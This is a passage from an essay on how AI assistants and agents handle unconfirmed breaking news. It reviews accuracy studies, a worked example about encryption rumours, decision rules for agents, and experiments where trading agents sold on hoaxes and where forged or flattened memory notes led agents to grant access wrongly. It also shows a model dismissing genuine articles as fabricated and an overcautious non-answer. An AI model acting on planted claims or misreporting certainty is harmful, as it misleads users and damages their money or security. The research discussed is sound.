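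In 123 of 12,600 answers (about 1% of answers and 8.2% of errors), the chatbot had the evidence but overrode it with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs. This is the study's closest measure of the disbelief in Gemini's reasoning. The category may also include cases unrelated to disbelief. For example, when one article gave the length of the India–Bangladesh border as 2,500 miles, models substituted the standard figure of 4,096 km.

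Overrides made up 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, compared with 6–10% for the other chatbots, but it was not clearly more likely than GPT-5 to override what it had read. Gemini 3 Pro made few errors overall, so its overrides come to about 28 of 2,100 answers, or 1.3%. GPT-5 made more than twice as many errors, so its lower share comes to between 18 and 31 answers.

These categories are approximate. All three AI models agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. A "retrieval" error may also be partly the chatbot's fault, because it often writes the search query and chooses which results to use.

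### Spotting a false premise and answering correctly

Over four days, the researchers asked each of the four chatbots 100 questions with a false premise. These questions were about US and Canadian news and had a sixth option, "insufficient information to answer". One asked who made up the group of six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. The BBC had instead described the nine people who died, and each of the first five options listed nine people, so a chatbot could have rejected them all just by counting.

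GPT-5 did barely better on these questions than chance, which is about 17% with six options.

Noticing the false premise and choosing the right answer were partly separate skills. Claude flagged 78 of the 100 false premises but answered only 46 questions correctly, so it chose a wrong option on at least 32 questions whose premise it had flagged. Grok 4 answered at least 11 questions correctly without flagging anything. Suzgun and colleagues say it found the true facts by searching.

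That explanation is uncertain because the paper describes a correct answer as recovering the true facts in one place and as declining to answer in another. In both altered questions the paper prints, the right choice is "insufficient information", so part of the gap between noticing and answering may reflect how willing each chatbot was to pick that option. The researchers also counted a premise as flagged if the chatbot questioned it in its reasoning, which a user might never see.

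The test doesn't show whether the chatbots that were best at catching false premises also reject true ones, because the ordinary questions had no "insufficient information" option for rejecting a true premise. Gemini 3 Pro flagged the most false premises, and it is also the model whose reasoning dismissed real news as satire. A general tendency towards suspicion could explain both. One model is too little evidence to establish this, but if it is right, training a model to challenge more premises could cause more false denials.

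### Out-of-date answers

The study by the European broadcasters and the BBC was broader but focused less on new events. In late May and early June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries questioned the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They assessed 2,709 answers to a shared set of 30 questions and found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

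The 45% figure includes answers with sourcing problems as well as inaccurate ones, although the headline of the press release, EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), could give the impression that all of them were false. Sourcing problems, such as a missing link or a link to a page that did not support the claim, were the most common and affected 31% of answers. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini had the worst overall result, with problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because 72% had sourcing problems. The rate of accuracy problems was between 18% and 22% for all four assistants.

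The EBU and BBC list outdated information among the most common accuracy problems but don't say how many answers it affected. When broadcasters asked who the pope was, about five weeks after Francis died, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each named him at least once. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. When RTP asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, Copilot described the 2024 vote and left out the one held in May 2025, a month before RTP asked.

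Assistants had the most trouble with fast-moving stories. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Journalists at Yle noticed that assistants often combined articles from different dates. Each article may have been accurate when it was published, but an answer that combines Monday's death toll with Friday's injury count gives figures that were never current at the same time.

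The assistants rarely avoided these errors by declining to answer. They refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two studies. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but the BBC assessed only 362 answers in the earlier study and 237 in the later one, so this smaller change could be due to chance.

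Chatbots give some outdated and inaccurate answers even about voting rules, which should be easier than breaking news because election officials publish the correct answers. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a September 2026 study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), tested chatbots on questions about the US midterm elections. For general questions in English, 6% of answers were outdated and another 6% were inaccurate. ISD judged that these answers could mislead people and affect their ability to vote, and a further 16% were incomplete or unclear. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its answers accurate, specific and complete, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84% and Muse Spark with 61%.

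Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November 2026, one day late. The previous year's elections were on 4 November, so the model may have kept the old day and changed only the year.

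## What should an assistant say about a claim it cannot yet verify?

When an assistant has searched and still can't tell whether a new claim is true, it has four main options. It can decline to discuss the claim until someone confirms or refutes it, pass the claim on with its source and time, repeat only what certain trusted outlets report, or weigh the evidence itself and state how confident it is.

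### Four policies

Declining makes most sense when a claim could do damage that a later correction would not undo. An assistant that won't discuss whether a named man is the gunman doesn't help spread a false accusation, and the user usually loses little by waiting until evening for the police statement. But many claims are never resolved, including nearly a third of the rumour threads that Zubiaga and colleagues studied. A user who gets no answer will also look elsewhere, perhaps in search results, which did worse than the chatbots in the NPR test that Huo reported. The assistant could instead refuse to judge the claim but still tell the user that nobody has confirmed it and when the police are due to speak. This is better than declining to discuss the claim at all, but only because it gives the user some of the evidence.

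An assistant that relays a claim with its source and time can be accurate even when the claim is false. "The local paper reported at 2:10 p.m. that the plant had closed" stays true if the plant turns out to be open, and someone who reads it the next morning can see how old it is. In the NPR test, researchers asked how many people had signed a petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president. ChatGPT replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited petition data. This told the user where the figure seemed to come from, which was the most important thing about it, without ChatGPT having to judge whether the figure was correct.

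Attribution helps only if the assistant gets it right and the reader knows what the source is worth. Huo describes a paper from Washington University in St. Louis which found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. "According to Thomas Germain's website" would have been an accurate attribution for the hot-dog story, but a reader who had never heard of him would have learned very little from it. An assistant can describe the source as well as name it, for example as "a personal website, and the only page on the subject", but this requires it to judge the source as well as relay the claim.

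A list of trusted outlets is quick to apply and hard to game, because it excludes a page posted yesterday on an unknown site. It would have kept out the hot-dog page and might have kept out some propaganda in the NPR test, where state-aligned sources appeared more often in answers where Claude failed to debunk a false story.

The best evidence for controlling what a model reads comes from a study led by Matthew DeVerna, described in Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. The team asked 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to predict how the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated more than 6,000 political claims over 18 years. The six possible ratings ranged from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

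The team scored the models on macro F1, the unweighted average of a model's scores on the six ratings. The score for each rating combines how often the model was right when it chose that rating with what share of the claims deserving it the model identified. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would get about 0.17 if the ratings were equally common. Models relying on memory scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3, and versions with advanced reasoning scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models rarely found relevant pages. The team then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's own articles and gave the models the most relevant ones with each claim. The best setup scored 0.90, compared with 0.27 without the summaries.

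This is strong evidence that models can use a good page once they have it. It is much weaker evidence that a list of trusted outlets would help, because the summaries came from the fact-checker whose ratings the models were predicting, and a fresh claim has no such article. NewsGuard also rated nearly 99% of the sources cited by the models with search as generally credible, so those models needed a page about the exact claim more than they needed better outlets. DeVerna and colleagues warn that the models could do worse on breaking news, where information is incomplete or changing.

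A strict list also excludes good evidence. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that the only existing rebuttal of one conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and that a chatbot had found it. A list doesn't keep out every error either, since the Telegraph ran the false story about a Chinese cargo plane landing in Iran. And people will argue over who belongs on it. In the Stanford study, the models' citations leaned left politically overall, even with PolitiFact excluded. The list is easier to defend as a starting estimate of an outlet's reliability, which other evidence can raise or lower.

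An assistant that weighs the evidence itself can notice that ten reports share one source, or that the company has denied the story. It can then tell the user how likely the claim is, which someone deciding whether to cancel a trip needs to know. The main objection is that models often judge badly and sound sure anyway. In Shah and Ozgur's experiment, the models stayed confident even when a single false article had misled them.

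A user can't check a bare "85% likely" and may trust it too much. So the assistant should give its reasons along with its estimate. If it writes "probably true, because the airline and the airport have both confirmed it", the user can open two links and see whether they did.

An assistant can combine these policies. It can use its own judgement to decide what to say, give the source and time in the same sentence as the claim, count an outlet's record as part of the evidence, and reserve silence for the few claims that do serious harm when repeated. The support for this combination is indirect, because the studies above tested only parts of it, mostly on claims that somebody had already checked.

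### What developers and newsrooms ask for

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI revised it around five values on 29 October 2026, according to the company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

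When NPR asked about its test, OpenAI cited a line in the version in force at the time that called for "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and for emphasis on the positions with the strongest scientific support. This is good advice for a question about vaccines, but it helps little with a report that a minister resigned an hour ago, which is not a scientific question and which the most reliable outlets may not have covered yet.

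The first version of OpenAI's Spec, from May 2024, ranked five possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order is sensible, but it doesn't settle when a model should hedge. Suppose the outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0, −2 and −6 points. Hedging is then better than not answering if the answer is more than 67% likely to be right, and confidence is better than hedging above 80%. If the two wrong answers are instead worth −1 and −3 points, these thresholds drop to 50% and 67%. The ranking also leaves out the option of describing who has reported what, which can be accurate whether or not the claim is true.

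Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the October version similar in practice to the old one. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Fresh claims are often hard cases. OpenAI told Reuters that its current models don't yet fully follow the revised text, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), which relays the Reuters report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

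Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is a constitution for its Claude models. In the text published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be as confident as the evidence warrants, to admit what it doesn't know and to be sceptical of low-quality websites. Michael Aciman, an Anthropic spokesperson, told NPR that Claude is also designed "to note when claims are disputed or when sources may conflict". That rule can easily miss a new claim, which may be undisputed only because nobody has examined it yet.

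Anthropic gave more specific advice in the system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation) it published for its 2025 models. It told Claude to avoid confirming or denying claims about events after the training cutoff when web search was off. Gemini 3 would not have called Andrej Karpathy's genuine articles fabricated if it had followed a rule like this. In prompts published in 2025, xAI told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a current event and to assume that viewpoints in the media were biased. That may help with a slanted story, but a false report of a resignation is a factual error rather than a biased viewpoint.

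These instructions don't specify how many sources a claim needs, or how to word a claim that has only one. Newsrooms have more exact rules. Under the BBC's Editorial Guidelines, accuracy matters more than speed, and journalists should normally attribute a claim they can't corroborate. The Associated Press generally requires more than one source when its sources are anonymous, and its reporters hold a story while they look for a second. It makes rare exceptions for an authoritative source who gives very detailed information.

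The BBC's rule on attribution works well for assistants, but the AP's practice of holding a story does not, because a user who asks about a claim has usually seen it already and wants to know whether to believe it. An assistant also can't phone a second source, but it can check, as the AP does, whether each article it reads relies on documents, named people or unnamed people, and on how many.

### Where the warning goes

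An accurate warning can fail if it comes too late in the answer. When Meta AI repeated the fake Le Point story about Ukrainian soldiers in France, it began by attributing the claim to the magazine, then wrote "Here's what's been reported." Its warning that it had found no confirmation from either government did not appear until the sixth paragraph, under the title "Context & caveats", and was repeated at the end.

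Morgan Wack told NPR that a caveat like this is better than none, but doubted that it excuses an answer in which users must first "scroll through seven things repeating disinformation". Readers who stop before the sixth paragraph leave with a false story and no warning, and people who copy only the opening into a message pass the story on without the warning.

The warning also missed the false attribution. An attributed claim contains two claims, that the source said something and that what it said is true. Meta AI cast doubt on the second but wrongly attributed the story to Le Point, which made it look well sourced. A better opening sentence would have given the most important facts to readers who go no further: "A video made to look like a Le Point report says so, but I can't find the story in Le Point, and neither government has confirmed it."

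An assistant should label a recent claim as unconfirmed only when its support is weak, because if every claim has the label, readers can't use it to tell which ones are more doubtful. Suppose an assistant reports 100 recent claims, of which 80 are true. If it labels all of them, a labelled claim is 80% likely to be true, the same as a claim picked at random. If it labels only the 30 with weak support, and half of those are true, a labelled claim is 50% likely to be true and an unlabelled one is 93% likely to be true (65 of 70).

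A specific warning is better than a general one like "Details may change," which applies to any story from the past day. If an assistant says "The death toll comes from one hospital, and rescuers haven't reached the north of the city," readers can see that the toll is likely to rise.

### How the answer varies with the claim

Two claims can be equally likely to be true and still need different answers, because a mistake about one may do far more harm. The potential harm should affect how much evidence the assistant requires before repeating a claim and what it says first, but not its estimate of how likely the claim is to be true.

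A change of office-holder is usually the easiest case, because an official source can settle it within minutes. The assistant should look for an announcement from the office itself and prefer it to an older page that names the previous holder. It should also distinguish an announced resignation from one that has taken effect, since a prime minister who resigns may stay in office until the party picks a successor. If one newspaper reports the resignation and the office has said nothing, the assistant can say so. It shouldn't treat the prime minister's name on the official website as a denial, because the page may be out of date.

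An accusation against a person needs more care, because the person it could harm usually isn't in the conversation to object. Attributing the accusation to a source does little to protect them. English defamation law generally treats someone who repeats an allegation as if they had made it themselves. If a user asks who carried out an attack and the only name comes from anonymous posts, the assistant should say that the police have not named anyone and leave the name out.

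If the user already knows the accused person's name and asks whether the rumour is true, silence won't protect anyone. The assistant can reply that it found no charge or official statement and, if so, that the posts trace back to one account. It should not declare the person innocent on that evidence, since a false denial can wrong an accuser. It should also distinguish between an arrest, a charge and a conviction, and include the accused person's response if there is one.

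For a scientific result, the assistant should say which checks the result has passed, and use different wording for a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a result that a second team has repeated and a proof that a computer has checked. The assistant can also be surer about some parts of a result than others. If a small trial posted yesterday found that a drug lowered blood pressure by 7 points, the assistant could fairly say that the drug may work and that the true effect is probably smaller, because first estimates are often too large.

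A company's statement about its own product usually mixes facts it knows with claims it wants people to believe. The company is the best source for the price and release date, but a poor one for whether the product is safe or better than its rivals, as with the cannabis gummies whose maker falsely claimed they had no side effects. An assistant can state the price plainly, attribute claims about safety or superiority to the company, and add, if true, that nobody else has tested the product yet.

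Emergency warnings are the strongest case for passing on a claim that is probably false. Suppose a family would spend $200 to leave home for a night and lose $50,000 by staying through a real flood. Leaving is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 0.4%, so even a warning that is only 10% likely to be true is worth heeding. The assistant should begin with what to do and where to find official alerts, and immediately add that nobody has confirmed the report. It should be very reluctant to call a warning false just because a search finds nothing, since its search engine may lag by an hour. But false warnings can also do harm, for instance by sending people down a road that the flood has cut off, so the assistant shouldn't invent evacuation advice.

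### A worked example from December 2026

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a secret key. Two of the most widely used kinds are RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. A large enough quantum computer could break both, so NIST, the US standards agency, has approved "post-quantum" replacements based on different mathematics.

For two weeks in late November, rumours spread that an AI model had broken encryption, including false posts that it had cracked RSA. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers. One described new ways for a quantum computer to attack two of the post-quantum standards, but *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three supported the security of such systems.

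An assistant might reasonably have concluded on 1 December that the rumours had come to nothing. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). This was a different discovery. An assistant that used the reassuring coverage of the four papers to dismiss the NSA's announcement would have been wrong, even though every article it cited was accurate.

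The companies gave their own account on 5 December, in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had intended.

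Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already confirmed the central fact. On 3 December its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". He said it concerned algorithms in use today. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reports that Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and said people generally "should not worry about their bank account security". Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needs a quantum computer.

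This confirmation is good evidence, though less independent than it looks. The NCSC learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions to the NSA when asked who had made the discovery. The confirmation is a separate check if the NCSC's cryptographers studied the mathematics themselves, but it adds less if they relied on the American assessment. Either way, the NCSC has no product to promote, unlike the two companies.

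The most specific reassurance is also the most thinly sourced. The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on 3 December that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, a version of RSA used in online finance, according to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). But Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who said Cloudflare had received a briefing, wrote on X, "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." This is compatible with the Financial Times report if Prince was advising which systems to replace, because the move to post-quantum encryption covers both anyway, but it may conflict with the report if he was hinting at what the models had found. Asked whether RSA-2048 had been broken, Prince also wrote "There are things worse than that", and then deleted the post, bloomingbit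 reports. An assistant can't determine what Prince meant and shouldn't base its answer on a guess about it.

The US notices also differed in tone. The NSA warned in its own notice of "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but in a notice issued with two other agencies it found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. They may be about different risks. The NSA pointed out that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, which matters much more for a military secret that must last twenty years than for this month's card payment. An assistant that quoted only one notice would make the news sound either much worse or much better than it was.

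| Claim | Support on 5 December | How to word it |
|---|---|---|
| AI models found weaknesses in encryption now in use | Both companies, the NSA and the NCSC | State it as fact and name the sources |
| There is no immediate threat to the public | Both companies and the NCSC; the joint US notice is similar | Attribute it to them |
| The findings did not break RSA-2048 | Two unnamed people, through one newspaper | "The Financial Times reports" |
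| The findings affect Bitcoin's signatures | No public evidence either way | Say that nobody has said |
| Which algorithms, by what method, found when | The companies and governments are withholding this | Say that they are withholding it |

The entry on Bitcoin is easy to get wrong. Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve signatures, and bloomingbit reported that Bitcoin's price fell about 15% on 3 December, to around $51,000. The fall shows that traders were worried, but they didn't know which algorithms were affected either.

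Suppose someone asks on the evening of 5 December whether AI has broken the encryption that protects their bank account. A poor answer might be:

> Yes, AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI have cracked the encryption behind online banking, including RSA. The NSA calls it a significant threat, and Bitcoin has already collapsed. You might consider moving your savings.

It turns a weakness in unnamed algorithms into a break in a particular one and contradicts the only published report about RSA-2048. It also quotes the more alarming of the two US notices and recommends a step that could do the user real harm. An over-cautious answer makes the opposite mistake:

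> The online reports about AI and encryption are unverified, and I can't confirm them. Claims like these often turn out to be false or exaggerated, so I suggest consulting official sources.

The official sources have already spoken, and the user would come away more doubtful of a discovery that the NCSC had called valid. The answer also fails to pass on the agency's reassurance about bank accounts, which was what the user wanted to know. A good answer could be this:

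> Probably not, and you don't need to move your money. Anthropic and OpenAI said today that their AI models had found weaknesses in some of the encryption the internet uses. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed on Thursday that the discovery is real, but said there is no immediate threat and people should not worry about their bank accounts. Nobody has said publicly which encryption methods are affected. The Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reports that RSA-2048, which online finance uses, is not broken. Updates to your phone and browser will bring you improved encryption, so it's worth installing them.

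The first sentence answers the question, and the word "probably" shows that the answer is uncertain. Each later sentence includes its source, so the user can tell an agency's statement from an anonymous tip. The answer leaves out Prince's posts and the price of Bitcoin because they would not help this user decide anything. If the user had asked about a Bitcoin wallet, the assistant would have had to start with "nobody has said".

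The assistant should change its answer a week later if the companies or an agency have named the algorithms by then. If the algorithms include elliptic-curve signatures, the assistant would need to tell Bitcoin owners so, and tell them what is known about how practical an attack is. The answer should also change if the NCSC withdraws its reassurance or brings forward its timetable, which gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030 to switch.

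Working code would be the clearest new evidence. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post about earlier findings, explains that anyone can verify a complete attack by running the code and checking whether it recovers keys and signs real messages. A method that only speeds up an attack is harder to check, even with a Lean proof.

More coverage alone should not change the assistant's answer, because wire stories such as ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) only bring the joint statement to more readers. The assistant also couldn't infer much from a week without news, because the people who know the details have chosen not to publish them. After such a week, it should keep the same answer, replace "today" with the date, and mention that the companies still have not named the algorithms.

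## When should an agent act on a fresh claim?

An assistant that answers a question can describe a claim as probably true and leave the decision to its user. An agent may itself act on the claim, by sending an email, selling shares, publishing a summary or saving the claim for a later task. It therefore has to decide how likely the claim must be before it acts, and whether to wait for better evidence.

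### Acting now, waiting and doing nothing

Suppose an agent that orders goods for a small shop reads that a supplier has gone bankrupt. If it cancels the order and switches to a rival, the shop gains $50 if the report is true and pays a $100 cancellation fee if it is false. Call the gain G, the loss L and the probability that the claim is true p. Acting is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average and doing nothing is worth zero, so acting is better when

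p > L/(G + L)

Here the threshold is 100/150, or 67%. If the agent is 90% sure of the report, switching is worth $35 on average.

Now suppose a court will publish its list of bankruptcies tomorrow, which will settle the matter. If the report is true, waiting costs $5, because the rival will have raised its price. Call this cost d. An agent that waits will act only if the claim is true, so waiting is worth p(G − d), or $40.50. It beats acting now when p(G − d) > pG − (1 − p)L, which simplifies to

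(1 − p)L > pd

The expected loss from acting on a false claim, on the left side, is $10. The expected cost of delay, on the right side, is $4.50. The agent should wait, even though the claim is probably true. G drops out because the agent collects it either way, provided d is smaller than G.

With these numbers, acting at once is better than waiting only if the claim is more than 95% likely to be true (100/105). If the claim is between 67% and 95% likely, the agent should act on it if it must decide now, but wait if it can easily check the claim tomorrow.

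An evacuation warning can reverse the result. The family from the previous section would spend $200 to leave home and lose $50,000 by staying through a real flood. Suppose an unconfirmed warning is 10% likely to be true. If it is true, waiting an hour for official word carries a one in ten chance that water cuts off the road, so the delay costs $5,000 on average. The expected cost of waiting is therefore $500, against $180 for leaving at once, which is a 90% chance of spending $200 needlessly. An agent that can alert the family should do so immediately, even though the warning is probably false.

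The second rule assumes that waiting will settle the matter. If there is only a 50% chance of an answer before the shop loses the option to switch suppliers, waiting is worth about $20 and acting now is better. (The probability itself can also fall while the agent waits, if people are checking the claim and nobody confirms it.)

An agent can often reduce the harm from acting on a claim that turns out to be false. A refundable booking would do little harm in that case, and an email drafted for the user's approval would do almost none.

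### The tariff headline of 7 April 2025

At about 8:30 a.m. in New York, after US share prices had been falling for days because of new tariffs, a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, whether President Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett replied that "the president is going to decide what the president's going to decide" (Czopek, *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause*, 2025). The table combines Czopek's account of what followed with CNN's in *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025).

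| Time | What happened | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| 10:09 | Share prices start to climb | Unknown |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an X account with about 700 followers, posts that Hassett says Trump is considering a pause | Trading desks, it said later |
| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an X account with 850,000 followers, repeats the headline | Another X post and the rise in prices, its owner said later |
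| 10:15 | CNBC anchors read it on air, and a banner soon follows | A headline whose source they were still looking for |
| 10:19 | Reuters sends out an alert | CNBC |
| 10:33 | CNBC reports that the White House calls the story "fake news" | The White House press secretary |

The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, jumped more than 8% in 30 minutes and then fell 5%, according to Axios (2025). It closed down 0.2% (Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025)). The false report of a tariff pause probably doesn't explain the whole jump, because prices were already recovering from their early lows, according to CNN. None of these accounts presents evidence that AI agents did the trading.

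By 10:19 an agent could have counted two X accounts, CNBC, Reuters and a soaring market as five signs that the story was true, but they could all have come from a single misreading of the interview. The rise in prices was especially misleading because the headline was helping to cause it, yet the owner of the Walter Bloomberg account took it as evidence for the headline. A rule requiring two established outlets would also have failed, since Reuters was citing CNBC. The interview was better evidence than any of these, and it had been public for almost two hours. The website ForexLive had also warned at 10:14 that the headline's source was unclear.

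The two rules lead to different decisions for a trader and a publisher. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that at 10:15 a buyer stood to gain another 3% if the story was true and lose 5% if it was false. Buying would make sense only if the story was more than 62.5% likely to be true. Waiting for the White House would not help much, because if the story was true, other buyers would take most of the 3% first. When d is as large as G, waiting is worth no more than doing nothing, so the trader has to choose between buying on poor evidence and not trading on the headline at all.

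For a news service, or an agent that writes a morning briefing, a short delay usually does far less harm than a false report. If Reuters had waited 14 minutes, it would have seen the denial before sending its alert. It withdrew the alert at 12:28, nearly two hours after the denial.

### What agents do with false news

Markets are also where researchers have tested agents most directly. *When Hallucination Costs Millions* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced CAIA, a benchmark of 178 questions about cryptocurrency. The researchers gave 17 models 23 tools, including web search and services that read the blockchain, the public record of every transaction. They had made sure that the right tools could answer every question, but 55.5% of the models' tool calls went to Google or Twitter searches and only 35.6% to specialised blockchain tools.

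One question was how many tokens people had launched in a month on the site Pump.fun. A single call to a data service would have answered it, but every model searched the web instead and put together a wrong answer from outdated blog posts and speculation on social media.

GPT-5 scored highest of the models, with 67.4% correct, compared with 80% for junior analysts, but that gap is imprecise because the analysts answered only a tenth of the questions. CAIA also doesn't separate errors caused by false pages from those caused by bad analysis, and a web search is sometimes the right choice. The agents answered questions and placed no trades. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that models of that generation often consulted second-hand sources when a primary record was available, but it doesn't measure how readily they act on false news.

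In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) told three models that they held 300 shares in a company, showed them recent prices and asked whether to buy, sell or hold. When the prompt included one unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company, GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares.

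They also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. The table shows how often each model sold.

| Hoax | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release about the company Emulex, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tweet from the hacked AP account, 2013 | about 4% or less | 99% | 96% |
| Report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | about 4% or less | 99% | 90% |
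| Tweet in the name of the drug maker Eli Lilly, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about the AP and Pentagon hoaxes, and in 307 of them it replied that the news needed confirmation. The second rule recommends this when a check is easy and likely to come soon. But Luna sold every time in response to the Emulex press release, which looked like an official document.

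Gemini's 96% is for a version of the AP tweet that referred to "the President". When the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold only 28% of the time and usually identified the hoax. It had apparently remembered the event, which would not help with a new hoax. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) likewise found, in an experiment mostly on the older GPT-4o mini, that trading agents responded more to marks of credibility, such as a named source, than to evidence.

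Selling on a rumour can be reasonable, because a single investor who sells at the current price may lose little if the rumour is false. The loss grows when many agents sell at once, as Wang and Saxena showed by putting copies of these models' decisions into a simulated market. The false report alone lowered the price by 0.1%. With 400 agents, the price fell by about 9.6% before recovering, and the agents' owners lost 5.2% of their holdings. Even when the bad news was true, investors whose agents rushed to sell ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind those who held. An agent that estimates G and L as if it were the only one reading the headline can therefore get both wrong.

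A rule requiring agents to find a second source before trading eliminated their effect, but only because nobody in the simulation confirmed the false report. When the rule failed for half of the 400 agents, as it might if a second outlet copied the first, the market still crashed in 88% of runs. Another safeguard limited the drop to 1.1% by freezing all orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall, without input from the model. The simulation represents a thinly traded share, so the effects may not be the same size in a large market.

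A safeguard outside the model can limit the damage from false claims without making the model any harder to fool. In *TradeTrap* (2025), fake news still drove one trading agent's decisions, but constraints in the agent's design kept its returns stable.

### Claims that an agent stores for later

Saving a claim in memory is also an action, though its effects may not appear until weeks later, when nobody remembers how weak the evidence was. Memory software can make this worse by leaving the doubt out of what it saves. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two products, mem0 and LangMem, that use a language model to turn conversations into short notes. Both rewrote a casual remark that someone called Alice had been promoted to administrator as an unqualified fact with a date attached.

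Kwon then gave different versions of this false claim to five models that decided whether to grant Alice's requests for access. When the note stated the claim flatly, every model granted 81% of the requests. Adding "probably" lowered the rate to between 0% and 40%. But four of the models treated "reportedly", which is common in news reports, exactly like a flat statement. Naming a source made little difference for most models, and a forged reference to an official record worked as well as the bare claim.

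A stored claim should keep its source, its date and its original degree of doubt, with the doubt stated in the sentence itself. Labeling a confident note "unverified" helped only partly. When Kwon instructed the memory software to preserve hedges, wrong grants of permission fell from 45% to 10%, but agents still acted on facts that people had stated firmly. When three of the models could check a reliable staff directory, they made no wrong grants. These tests used small, invented scenarios about permissions and did not involve news.

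A poor note from the morning of the tariff story would be "Trump is considering a 90-day tariff pause." A better one would be:

> At 10:15 a.m. on 7 April 2025, CNBC anchors said Kevin Hassett had apparently said Trump would consider a 90-day tariff pause, but they had not found the source. The agent should look for a White House reply at 10:45 and check the claim again before using it. The 10:20 briefing to the sales team included this claim.

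The recheck time should depend on when evidence is likely to arrive, for example at a press conference or in a company filing. None of the experiments described here tested this proposal, but there is good evidence that agents need some prompt to recheck. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when later information makes an older memory invalid, and the best model scored 55.2%. Those memories were about users' lives, such as a cycling commute interrupted by a broken leg.

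At 10:45 the agent would add to its note that the White House had denied the story. It should not shorten the note to "the tariff pause is fake news", because on 9 April Trump announced a real 90-day pause on some tariffs for every country except China. An agent relying on the shortened note might have told its user that this announcement was a hoax.

Storing a correction beside the old claim may not ensure that an assistant uses the correction. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two small open models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the newest fact appeared with three unrelated statements. When an outdated version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. The outdated versions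 often matched what the models had learned in training, so the effect may be weaker for news that is new to a model.

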